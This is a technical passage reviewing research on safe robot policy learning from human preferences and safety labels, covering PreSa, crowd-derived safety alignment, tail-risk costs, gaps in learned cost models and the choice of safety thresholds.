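Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask people two separate questions. For each pair of short recordings, which one does the task better? And is each recording safe or unsafe? Their method, PreSa, trains the policy to agree with the first set of answers, subject to a constraint based on the second:

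average probability of the correct safety label ≥ δ

That figure comes from the policy's own action probabilities. The policy labels a recording correctly if it makes safe behaviour more likely, and unsafe behaviour less likely, than a reference level. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts how strongly training enforces the constraint. An engineer can't tell from the limit δ how often the robot will hit the vase, because δ isn't a collision rate. On a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54. At 0.85 the cost was still 1.13, so only the strictest setting met the task's limit of 1.

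Gong and colleagues also collected judgements from real people on two simulated driving tasks. PreSa drove safely in 85% of attempts, while a policy trained on one overall preference per pair did so in 77%. This only weakly supports the suggestion, from the discussion of pooled rankings, to ask people separate questions. With 30 attempts per task, the difference is about 51 safe attempts out of 60 against 46, which could easily be due to chance.

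### What a crowd agrees on

People who want different things may still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover that agreement from comparisons made by people with different goals. They assume each person's reward is a personal reward minus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. If K is large enough, everybody ranks any safe attempt above any unsafe one. For 100-step attempts with personal rewards of at most 1 per step, any K above 200 is enough.

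A single reward model fitted to all the comparisons will then give safe attempts higher scores. But it will also favour attempts that serve the personal goals, especially those of whoever supplied the most comparisons. Adding its score to the reward for a new task can pull the robot towards the majority's old goal, and the result depends heavily on how much weight the score is given.

Lin and Brown therefore model each person separately. Their program infers a code from each person's comparisons and learns a way of behaving, or skill, for each code. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these skills from moment to moment, guided only by that task's reward. If every skill avoids the shared dangers, a combination of skills should mostly avoid them too.

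The table gives averages over six simulated environments. A reward of 1 matches that of a method with access to the true safety costs, and a cost of 1 matches that of a policy trained only for the new task.

| Training for the new task | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Equal blend of task reward and crowd reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Choosing among skills (better of two versions on each measure) | 0.93 | 0.02 |
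| True safety costs | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the skill-based method performed about as well as before, while the blended reward did noticeably worse. The study's raters had different aims, but a program generated their answers and gave them all the same idea of safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, the robot became less safe but its task reward barely changed, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

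People must supply the comparisons, a record of which ones came from the same person, and a reward for each new task. They must also actually agree with each other. The earlier raters who valued the vase at 50 and 1,000 seconds don't agree, so the program would learn both passes as acceptable skills and would choose the close pass when a new task rewarded speed.

### Severe failures, missing hazards and the choice of limit

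Suppose one robot scuffs the table on every run, at a cost of 2, and another does no damage except in one run out of 1,000, at a cost of 2,000. Both have an expected cost of 2, so an expected-cost limit treats them alike. The average over the worst fifth of runs is 2 for the first robot and 10 for the second. Burnwal and colleagues report this kind of average for OSIL and SafeMIL, but neither method uses it in training. Frequency and severity also ranked models differently in SafeVLA-Bench, where π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of the nine kitchen models but the worst score for the depth of its violations.

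Learned costs are also limited to what the examples show. If every marked recording involves the vase, nothing in the data teaches the cost model to penalise dragging a lamp off the table by its cable. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may fail to avoid a danger that is missing from the marked set, and that the marks can carry the biases of whoever made them. A low learned cost in testing therefore does not show that a policy is safe, because the cost model will still miss any hazard it missed in training.

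The data can't determine the limit either. Fan and colleagues took their thresholds from safety standards, hardware limits and similar references. The ranking of models mostly stayed the same when they changed the thresholds moderately, but halving the force threshold altered the safety ranking considerably.

For the vase, a 2% limit implies that avoiding a collision is worth 200 seconds on the first table and 800 on the crowded one. An owner who would give up at most 300 seconds to avoid a collision would find the limit too loose on the first table, where it allows some close passes, and too strict on the crowded one, where it forces slow passes.
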